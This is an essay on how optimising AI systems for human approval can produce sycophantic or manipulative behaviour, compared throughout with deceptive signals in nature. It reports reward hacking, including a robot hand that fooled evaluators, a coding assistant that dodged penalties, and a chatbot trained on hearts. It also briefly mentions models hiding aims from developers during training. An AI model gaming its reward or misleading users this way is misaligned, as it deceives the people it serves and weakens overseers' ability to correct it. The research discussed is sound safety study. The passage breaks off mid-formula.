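# How optimising for approval can produce AI systems that manipulate their users

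## How users' reactions become a training target

Developers of chatbots, recommender systems and other AI products routinely use people's reactions to improve these products. Someone rates an answer, taps a thumbs-up, keeps talking or comes back the next day, and the developer adjusts the system to draw more of the same reaction. This method is inexpensive and captures preferences that nobody could write down as a rule. But people sometimes react well to things that do them no good, so a system trained on their reactions can get better at drawing those reactions without improving in any other way.

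Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her lease lets her move out early. The assistant says it does and explains the relevant clause clearly and confidently. How good the answer is for her depends on what the lease says, and she may not find out until she hands in her notice. Meanwhile, she judges it by what she can tell while reading. The developer's training software has no access to the answer's value to her or to her opinion of it. It uses a score that records or predicts somebody's reaction to the answer.

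*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives these quantities symbols. $R^*$ is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Measuring it requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating an individual person gives, typically in limited time. Such raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score used in training. It is an automated imitation of $R^{\text{human}}$ and inherits its weaknesses.

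Such a stand-in is called a *proxy*, meaning something measurable that a developer optimises a system for in place of what the developer wants. Here the training score is a proxy for a person's opinion, which is itself a proxy for the truth about the lease.

### Where the score comes from

Developers ask or pay people, called *evaluators*, to grade a system's outputs. *Users* are the people the system serves. The standard way to turn evaluators' judgements into a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards and shifting towards whatever earned more. In RLHF, the reward comes from human opinion.

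The obstacle is quantity. A program may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can sit and grade all of it. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second model to predict what the person would say. Their software took clips of one or two seconds from the behaviour of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and showed them in pairs to a contractor. The contractor picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare, and spent three to five seconds on the average pair. The researchers then fitted a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings and scores outputs during training. It gives each clip a total, $\hat r$, and turns two totals into a prediction:

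$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

If clip A's total score is one point higher than clip B's, the formula predicts that the contractor will pick A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The program then trains on the reward model's scores, the contractor compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

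Under this scheme, a small amount of human judgement can guide a large amount of training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one evaluator's time. The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, and its scores for nearly all of that practice came from a prediction of the evaluator's opinion.

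Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random. This allows for occasional slips but not for an evaluator who makes the same mistake every time, because the reward model cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference.

With a chatbot, evaluators compare written replies instead of clips, but the rest of the method is the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues argue that trained annotators who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They instead built a reward model from the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot attach to roughly one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with return visits. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart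 was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The association may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot presumably give more hearts and also come back more.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further source of reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, turns programmers' live responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

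Users' behaviour can serve as a training signal even when they give no explicit rating. Recommender systems have long used clicks and watch time this way, and *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to companion chatbots on the Chai platform. In the simplest version of the labelling, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. A reward model trained on such labels then picked the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. Average conversation length rose by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%. Under this labelling rule, a reply counts as a failure even if the user left because it had solved their problem.

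The assistants' makers know that time spent is a poor measure of benefit. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives less weight to time spent or clicks than to whether people leave having done what they came for, though the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a better proxy for benefit than minutes, but still an imperfect one, because people go back to things for many reasons.

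### What an update does

As OpenAI explains in its account of the April 2025 update, the language model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them, then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The adjustment doesn't depend on why a response rated well, so it reinforces a clear explanation and a flattering one equally if they earn the same score.

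In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of one chatbot. All three had the same weights on helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. They then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% respectively, and in some conversations the 0.3 version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This happened because users tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye, even though the goodbyes had not caused the hearts.

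Training on heart reactions pushed a chatbot to end conversations, while Chai's labels favour replies that prolong them, in both cases regardless of whether the user has finished.

Han and colleagues also report that the average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the strongest. That score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The annotators' predicted approval therefore fell while users' approval rose, which doesn't settle which group judged better. One hint is that the heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it was mostly rewarding something other than accuracy.

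Users' reactions can shape a system even when they aren't used to update its weights. The Chai experiment only filtered the chatbot's outputs, without changing its weights. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI runs A/B tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A developer who builds several candidates and ships the one users like best is also selecting for their reactions, though more coarsely than by training on them.

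### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the real goal in ordinary cases. Optimisation then searches well beyond those cases for whatever scores highest. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system obtains a high score by means that do not serve the score's purpose.

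The best-known example, in which nobody is misled, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress round the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points along the way had changed which strategy was best. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Finds A Way* that the program would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, or if the targets had been placed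 slightly differently.

Anyone watching that boat can quickly see that it is not racing. An obvious remedy is to have someone watch, and OpenAI's post suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Six months later, the company published a case in which human feedback itself failed.

A simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. As in the backflip experiment, evaluators watched video clips and chose the better attempt. The hand came to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to evaluators to be holding the object when it was not. This could happen without any plan to deceive. Some early, clumsy attempts happen to end with the hand in front of the object. These look like successes or near-successes on screen, so evaluators prefer them, the reward model scores that position highly, and training produces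 more of it. Hovering in the right spot is also much easier than closing fingers round an object.

OpenAI gives the hand as an example and doesn't say how often the trick occurred. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This worked, but it improved only the evaluators' view of the scene. The researchers could do this only because they had noticed the trick and knew which visual cue was missing.

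The boat and the hand both exploit a proxy. The boat's proxy is a points count, which an onlooker can overrule, but the hand's is the onlooker's own judgement, so the person who should notice the failure has been fooled by it. Wen and colleagues draw the same distinction. An output that games only the automatic score does limited harm because people who recognise it as bad can reject it, but when an output also games their judgement, they may not recognise the problem. The subject here is how training on people's reactions can favour this second kind of output, which exploits people's judgement instead of serving them, and how far it does so in practice.

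Human judges are not always fooled. Jackson and colleagues found two reward hacks in Cursor's assistant. In one, the assistant emitted broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. In the other, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The company corrected both. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get something done, and that if a reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Much depends on whether the reward does capture that. A programmer can run the code and see within minutes whether it works, but the tenant with her lease had no comparable way to check the answer before she gave it a thumbs-up.

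### Two neighbouring problems

Reward hacking of this sort is easy to confuse with the worry that a system might acquire aims of its own. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that stay capable in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. For instance, an agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a game level kept running to the end after experimenters moved the coin. In the most worrying version, the system hides such aims and behaves well during training so that its developers don't change them. The robot hand had no such hidden aim. Training taught it to do what its reward favoured, and it did so during training, so a check on whether it was pursuing that reward would have found nothing wrong.

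The other related case is someone ordering a system to deceive people, as in a disinformation campaign. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set that case aside to study systems that manipulate without their designers' intent, for instance because approval, clicks or watch time reward it. Whether this counts as manipulation when nobody intends it depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues still hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictably those systems behave. Wen and colleagues point out that many experiments on misleading models induce the behaviour deliberately, through instructions to deceive, malicious training examples or rewards designed to be hacked. These experiments show what a model can do when it has been set up to mislead, but not whether ordinary training on people's honest reactions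 has the same effect.

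## Deceptive signals in nature and what the comparison shows

The robot hand fooled its evaluators without anyone planning it. Biologists have studied similar unplanned deception in birds, insects and flowers for decades. In biology, a *signal* is a trait or action that changes a receiver's behaviour because of what the receiver takes it to indicate. A chick's begging call indicates hunger, and a firefly's flash indicates a possible mate. Some signals mislead the receiver and persist because the mistake benefits the sender. This is called *functional deception*, and it does not depend on the sender's mental state, so even a flower can do it.

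A deceptive signal can begin by accident. If a variant happens to draw a useful response, its bearers leave more offspring, which inherit it. Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* attract male bees with alkenes, hydrocarbons that also occur in the mating scent of female bees. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of the 20 related orchid species they examined. They infer that the ancestors of *Ophrys* made these compounds before any flower used them to deceive. Presumably some flowers then smelled slightly more like a female bee than others did and received more visits. The robot hand's trick may have begun in a similar way.

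### Exaggerated eggs and bills

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, tested which features of an object trigger an animal's response. Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch, and their chicks peck at the patch to make a parent regurgitate food. Chicks can rely on the patch because a parent's bill is normally the only object near the nest that has one. In the yellow-legged gull, a similar species, the number of pecks correlates closely with how often the parents feed the chick, according to *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*.

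Tinbergen then offered chicks a long red rod with three white rings at the end. The rod looked nothing like a gull, but it drew 26% more pecks than a realistic plaster head, according to the Peninsula Clarion, an Alaskan newspaper. The rod was a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for.

Adult gulls make a similar mistake with eggs. Size and speckling help them recognise the eggs they need to sit on. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes experiments in which herring gulls preferred a slightly larger, more finely speckled model egg to their own. According to *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, birds in other classic experiments chose to sit on a gigantic cube of the wrong colour.

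A plausible explanation is that real eggs vary within narrow limits, so preferring bigger ones does a gull no harm and selection never set an upper limit. The preference fails only when an egg is absurdly big, which makes it an example of Goodhart's law.

The gull work needs some caution. Carel ten Cate, in an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013), documents how Tinbergen changed his account of the red-patch study over the years, and discusses whether his expectations influenced it. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) thought the beak-colour experiments were worth repeating and extending. The long thin bill may not work on every gull species. When Hailman tried one on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, the ordinary bill shape was still among those that worked best.

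### The cuckoo's begging call

The common cuckoo depends on its hosts' mistakes. A female lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches first and, still blind and naked, pushes out the other eggs and any chicks. The warblers feed it for about five weeks, although it grows to six times their weight.

The warblers readily accept the chick, since they will feed any chick in the nest. But that one chick has to obtain as much food as a whole brood. Reed warblers adjust their feeding to the open mouths, or gapes, they see in the nest and the rate of calling they hear. This normally works, because more mouths and more calls mean more hungry chicks.

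Biologists had long supposed that the cuckoo's bright red gape was a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the gapes of the hosts' own nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these nestlings no more food than they gave the controls.

The call turned out to matter more. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo manages about 5.6. In Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, the researchers separated the effect of the call from that of the chick's size:

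- They replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it at a lower rate than a cuckoo, roughly as often as they would feed one warbler chick.
- They then added a loudspeaker playing cuckoo calls. The warblers now fed the blackbird or thrush as much as a cuckoo.
- Playing the calls of a reed warbler brood had the same effect, which supports the idea that the cuckoo's call works by resembling a brood.
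- As a check on the loudspeaker itself, they played calls beside natural warbler broods. The calls of one warbler chick did not increase feeding, but cuckoo calls and brood calls did.

So a large chick is not enough, but adding the right sound makes up the difference. Kilner and Davies (1999) conclude in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* that the rapid call compensates for the cuckoo's single gape. In *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, an interview with Sridhar (2017), Rebecca Kilner says that cuckoo chicks "just tap into the existing rules". She adds that Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo compensates for its single gape differently, by displaying bare patches of wing skin that look like extra mouths.

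A cuckoo chick's call is exaggerated for a single chick, but warblers feed it only about as much as an average brood of their own. They can work harder for a short time. The cuckoo needs its hosts for weeks, however, and Davies suggests that it may not benefit from overstimulating them if they cannot keep up the higher rate.

The cuckoo chick's begging call does not work on every bird. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitise, and expected the parents to bring more food. Males brought less than they did in silence or when they heard swallow chicks. Females also brought less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The comparisons are imperfect, since the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow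 ones and the silent hour always came first, but they showed no sign of the predicted increase. A signal that exploits one receiver's rule can fail on a receiver with a different rule.

### Fireflies and orchids

Male fireflies flash as they search for mates, and females of their species flash back. A male approaches when he sees the right reply, which usually leads him to a female of his own species. Females of some *Photuris* species reply to males of other species, then catch and eat the males that come, as *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* describes. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* explains that the female also gets defensive steroids from her prey. *Photuris* cannot make these steroids, which protect her and her eggs from predators.

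A male could avoid this fate by ignoring every reply, but then he would never mate, so too much caution can be as bad for him as too little.

Male thynnine wasps in Australia face similar pressure. The females live mostly underground and surface only to mate. A female releases a scent, and the first male to arrive carries her off, so a male that stopped to inspect her would often lose her. Hammer orchids exploit this haste, according to *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps*. The flower resembles a female wasp and attracts males by scent, and pollination usually happens when a male tries to mate with it.

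*Ophrys* orchids in Europe do the same to bees and wasps with scent, appearance and texture. The male gets nothing from the encounter and usually loses interest within minutes, according to *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*. But the orchid needs a male to make the mistake twice, once to pick up pollen and once to deliver it to another flower. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* describes the method as far less successful than providing nectar. Still, deception is common among orchids. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* gives a figure of 6,500 to 8,000 deceptive species, about a third of all orchids, though most of these resemble flowers with food and only some resemble female insects.

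### Why prediction creates an opening

In their 1978 chapter *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?*, the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that selection favours a signal for its effect on the receiver's behaviour, whether or not the signal conveys anything true. Biologists had tended to describe signalling as an exchange of information that helped both sides. Dawkins and Krebs called it manipulation, without claiming any intent. Whether that word fits a cuckoo chick depends on the definition.

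That account made receivers look passive. Krebs and Dawkins gave them an active part in a second chapter, *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984). An animal that can predict what another will do next has an advantage, so selection favours receivers that respond to early cues. Krebs and Dawkins used "mind-reading" to mean only this kind of prediction. For example, a dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so dogs that retreat at the sight of bared teeth escape some bites. Once they do this reliably, another dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without biting.

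A receiver can therefore be exploited through the same rule that lets it predict. A warbler that ignored begging calls would be safe from the cuckoo's call, but it would feed its own chicks badly.

Krebs and Dawkins expected that when sender and receiver both gain from the response, signals could become quiet and use little energy, because the receiver is trying to detect them. When the receiver loses by responding, they expected it to evolve resistance, and senders to evolve louder and more repetitive signals to overcome that resistance.

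### What keeps most signals honest

If responding to a signal did more harm than good on average, selection would favour receivers that ignored it. Misleading signals therefore usually survive alongside a larger number of honest ones, and several conditions keep the honest ones in the majority.

Reed warbler chicks don't all call like cuckoos because begging has drawbacks and they share interests with their family. Begging uses energy and can attract predators, as Tian and colleagues note. In a brood of four, a chick that called faster would bear the whole burden of calling but share the extra food with its nestmates. It is also related to those nestmates and to the parents it would wear out. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest and eats all the food its call brings.

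Deception also lasts longer when it is rare, because defences have costs. Davies works this out for warblers deciding whether to reject an egg that closely resembles their own. Let $p$ be the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg. A pair that accepts every egg keeps four eggs in an ordinary nest and loses everything in a parasitised one. A pair that tries to reject picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and may crack others, which leaves it with an average of 3.6 eggs in an ordinary nest and 1.75 in a parasitised one. Rejection pays when

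$$1.75p + 3.6(1-p) > 4(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 19%. Across Britain the figure is about 6%. Accepting the occasional cuckoo is the better policy for most warblers, and in experiments they accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs.

Receivers also adapt to how common deception is. At Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to 2–6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk. Their weaker defences presumably make later cheating easier.

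Some errors persist because the opposite error is worse. Female cuckoos have a call that resembles a hawk's, and University of Cambridge (2017) reports that hearing it makes reed warblers less likely to reject a foreign egg. Ignoring the call might save a warbler's brood from a cuckoo, but the warbler might die if the call came from a real hawk.

The same reasoning may explain why warblers feed such an obviously foreign chick. If parents learned to recognise their young from their first brood, a pair whose first brood was a cuckoo would reject its own chicks from then on. Davies reports a calculation in which accepting any chick does better than learning under these conditions. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Kilner and a colleague were later surprised to find Australian hosts that do reject cuckoo chicks.

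Davies (2011), in *Cuckoo adaptations*, distinguishes between tricks, which evade a host's defences and co-evolve with them, and "tuning", which fits an accepted egg or chick to the host's way of incubating and feeding. Tuning might not always provoke a counter-adaptation. It can also happen within one chick's life. An Australian cuckoo studied by the University of Cambridge adjusts its begging call to the species raising it, using a long rasp for thornbills and a purer note for other hosts. Davies had earlier asked whether chicks might develop such calls through conditioning, by keeping the sounds that brought the most food. If so, the process would be close to reinforcement learning from the host's reactions.

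### Images that drive neurons harder than nature does

Two experiments published in 2019 show that a computer search can find supernormal stimuli without any organism evolving to produce them. In one, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to complex objects such as faces. A neural network turned strings of numbers into pictures. The software showed the monkey a batch of pictures, kept the strings whose pictures made the recorded neuron fire most, and recombined and altered them to make the next batch. The pictures began as meaningless textures, but over many rounds they came to include shapes resembling parts of faces and other objects. Many drove the neuron harder than the natural images the team tried.

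In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted an artificial network to predict how neurons in an earlier visual area, V4, would respond to a picture. They then adjusted the pixels of new pictures to raise the predicted response, and showed these pictures to monkeys. On average the neurons fired about 40% more than they did for natural images, though the researchers' control of them was imperfect.

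These procedures closely resemble the two ways of training an AI system on people's reactions. Ponce's team guided their search with neurons' live responses, much as a developer trains a system on users' clicks or ratings. Bashivan's team used a model of the neurons' responses, as RLHF uses a model of people's ratings. Their result also bears on the concern that outputs optimised against a reward model might only exploit its quirks and leave real people unmoved, because much of the effect carried over from the model to the living brain.

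The experiments show that optimising for a response can find unnatural inputs that produce more of it, even when nobody knows in advance what those inputs will look like. But a neuron's firing rate is very different from a person's judgement. The researchers set out to find extreme responses, and the experiments did not show that the monkeys believed anything false or acted against their interests.

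### How far the comparison holds for AI

Orchids and the other biological cases show that a misleading signal can arise without a planner. Three conditions are enough: outputs vary, a receiver's response determines which outputs become more common, and the receiver has an *exploitable error*, a regular mistake in judgement that an output can trigger to gain approval it does not merit. Training on human approval meets the first two conditions by design, and human judgement has at least some exploitable errors. An AI system could therefore come to mislead people without first forming an intention to do so.

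Deceptive signals in nature show that this process can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will occur in AI systems. Many natural signals are honest. Plenty of flowers provide nectar, and most begging chicks are hungry. Biology also shows some conditions that make deception more or less likely, and AI training differs from nature in several of them.

Some of the differences make manipulation by AI systems easier to limit. Unlike a warbler, which cannot retrain a cuckoo or examine why it is feeding one, users can complain, switch to another product or supply the ratings that retrain the system. Developers' interest in keeping customers somewhat resembles the shared interest between a chick and its parents. Developers can also read outputs, run controlled comparisons, check answers against the facts and change the objective. Researchers noticed the robot hand's trick, for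 example, and the Meta chatbot's needless goodbyes.

These remedies work only if somebody notices the failure. A user who finds an answer useless may complain or leave, as a bee soon loses interest in a flower that gives it nothing. But a tenant misled about her lease doesn't yet know she has anything to complain about, so she gives the answer a thumbs-up, which rewards the mistake. Correction therefore works worst on failures that please people for a long time.

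Manipulation is harder to resist when a system changes faster than its users can learn. Warblers at Wicken Fen changed their behaviour over about a decade, and genetic defences take far longer to evolve. People learn faster than warblers, and a warning may help them, but Cursor can retrain its assistant several times in a day. When a system trains against a fixed reward model, the model stands in for a person but cannot learn, however many times the same trick works on it. Collecting fresh human comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps only if the people making them have learned to recognise the trick.

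Language models also lack most of the restraints on begging. A chick that calls too much burns energy and may attract a predator, but a language model faces no penalty for sounding confident or flattering users unless its developers build one into the reward. An animal's signals, like everything else it does, must also serve survival and reproduction, while a training process can optimise for approval directly.

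People face a calculation similar to the warblers'. If checking an answer takes effort worth $c$ and catching an error saves $L$, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above $c/L$. As an assistant becomes more accurate, its users have less reason to check, so the errors that remain may be more likely to get past them. Checking less is sensible for small questions. It is riskier for a lease, where $L$ may be several months' rent and a tenant who has often found the assistant right may underestimate the chance of an error. An exploitable error that training finds can also reach every user of a popular model at once, which increases the harm but gives developers more chances to spot it.

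## What manipulation is and whether it requires intent

Dawkins and Krebs described animal signals as manipulation without assuming that the animals intended to manipulate. In ordinary speech the word usually implies intent, which would exclude a cuckoo chick that gets another species to feed it by begging. A chatbot trained on approval is harder to classify. It may have no aim of its own, but it writes the kind of sentences people use to manipulate each other, and training reinforces the ones that win approval.

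*Deception* is leading someone to believe something false. On the traditional view, which Carroll and colleagues summarise, the deceiver also intends this and thinks the belief false. *Manipulation* is broader, covering any influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, and it need not involve falsehood. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a flight might tell you about real plane crashes. *Persuasion*, in the sense used here, offers reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. *Coercion* removes every acceptable choice but one, so its victim gives in because her judgement is working. Some influence fits none of these categories, such as dressing up for a job interview, an example the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) borrows in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*.

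*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The word describes a system's behaviour, whatever its effect on users. Sycophancy deceives users who believe it, and manipulates users when it wins their approval by appealing to their liking for praise. A user who sees through it may be neither deceived nor manipulated.

Five cases help to compare the definitions:

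- A cuckoo chick calls like a whole brood, and the warblers feed it accordingly.
- A chatbot flatters its users because training rewarded flattery.
- A doctor explains a diagnosis accurately, in a reassuring manner.
- A health agency warns smokers with a true but frightening picture of diseased lungs.
- An assistant misreads a lease by chance and gives the tenant the answer she hoped for.

### Accounts that require an intention

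Robert Noggle's influential account, as Klenk describes it, defines manipulation by an intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A scammer who poses as a relative and texts for money fits this definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, also requires intent. The manipulator must intend to change the target's decision, have an incentive to do so, and have some room to deny it.

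These accounts separate manipulation from accidents and identify somebody to blame. But Klenk describes a website owner whose software tests several page designs on visitors and automatically installs the winner. The owner only wants more sales. If the winning design happens to trick customers, the site manipulates them even though nobody intended it to. The same difficulty arises when the manipulation comes from an AI system that has no intentions, or none that anyone can identify.

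Other definitions focus on the influence itself. One popular view is that manipulation must be hidden, but Klenk gives two counterexamples. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers may recognise the ploy. A company deliberately makes a subscription tedious to cancel, and its subscribers know it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds guilt trips as another counterexample. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, exposing it would end it, which shifts the burden of prevention onto victims.

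Another view is that manipulation is influence that bypasses rational deliberation. This definition is too broad, because people also accept a trustworthy witness's word without deliberating, and the witness isn't manipulating them. Adding "instead of informing it" to the definition helps, since testimony does inform deliberation.

### Accounts that do not

Signalling theory defines deception without referring to anyone's mind. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), call a signal deceptive when the receiver responds as if it meant something that isn't true, and the response benefits the sender. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), says a signal misinforms when it makes a false state of affairs more probable to the receiver, and deceives when this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte,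 in *Deception: a functional account* (2018), drop the requirement that the sender gain and the receiver lose, and count a signal as deceptive if its function is to misinform.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his business plan is brilliant, and he enjoys the praise but never acts on it. He has lost little, so Skyrms's definition may not apply, but Artiga and Paternotte's still could.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) do not require intent for manipulation, but they do require that the user's reaction benefit the system, so that errors are excluded. Since a chatbot does not eat or reproduce, they count a reaction as benefiting the system if it serves the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues reply that considering the objective alone is not enough, because a language model can also learn manipulative habits by imitating its training text.

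Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a system is deceptive if its behaviour regularly misleads people and optimisation for something other than truth, such as pleasing users, explains the pattern. The system does not need to have beliefs or goals. They count sycophancy as a form of deception.

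True statements can create systematically false beliefs. In *Algorithms of Deception!*, the blogger Zack Davis imagines a program that draws random numbers and reports every 4 to a listener, but only a fifth of the other numbers. Each report is true, but a listener who tallies them will conclude that 4s make up about 25% of the original numbers, when they make up about 6%. A chatbot could similarly mislead a user about her business plan by mentioning all its strengths and few of its weaknesses.

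Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of indifference. A manipulator aims to have some effect on a person, but the aim of revealing reasons to that person does not guide the choice of method. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) quotes an earlier version, in which the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for it. A scammer, for example, need not care about trickery as such and would be honest if that worked better.

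The website owner is indifferent in this sense. Klenk adds that the definition can apply even to a machine with no attitudes, if the method is judged by its function. A recommender functions manipulatively if its "watch next" button exists to keep people watching and not to show them reasons to watch. He credits Pepp and colleagues (2022) with an earlier, more detailed discussion of defining manipulation without intention.

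Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. For the flattering chatbot, the comparison might be with a version of the same model trained on expert judgements of accuracy. The weak point is the phrase "reveal reasons", which he concedes needs more work. He also sees a risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad.

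### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They describe four axes along which definitions differ.

An *incentive* exists when influencing people in some way would raise the system's reward in training. Whether one exists depends on how much power the system has over people and how far ahead it optimises. For instance, a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but it might over many. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to learn it. The behaviour can also occur without an incentive, because an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

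A system has *intent*, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They found no agreed way to measure this. But leaving intent out is also a problem, because the other three criteria can then cover behaviour that seems accidental, such as a random action during training that is covert and harmful and happens to be rewarded.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably essential to manipulation. When she is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. The cookie example makes this hard to accept, because a buyer who recognises the ploy may not have agreed to it but can still walk away, so nobody has coerced her.

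On one proposal, a system *harms* a person if she would have been better off without its action. It is hard to know how she would have fared, because people's tastes and opinions change anyway and any choice of baseline involves a value judgement. Some apparent manipulation is also beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registration, largely because changing a default takes effort. But if all deliberate influence counts as manipulation, regardless of harm, then so does a program's ordering of maths exercises to help students learn.

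### Intention as a formula

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to define intention precisely enough to test for it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

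The formal version uses a causal model of a decision, which is a diagram showing what affects what, including the agent's utility, $U$. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let $\hat\pi$ be another policy it could have followed. Let $Y$ be a set of outcomes and $W$ the circumstances in which the agent is supposed to intend them. The main condition is that for some $\hat\pi$,

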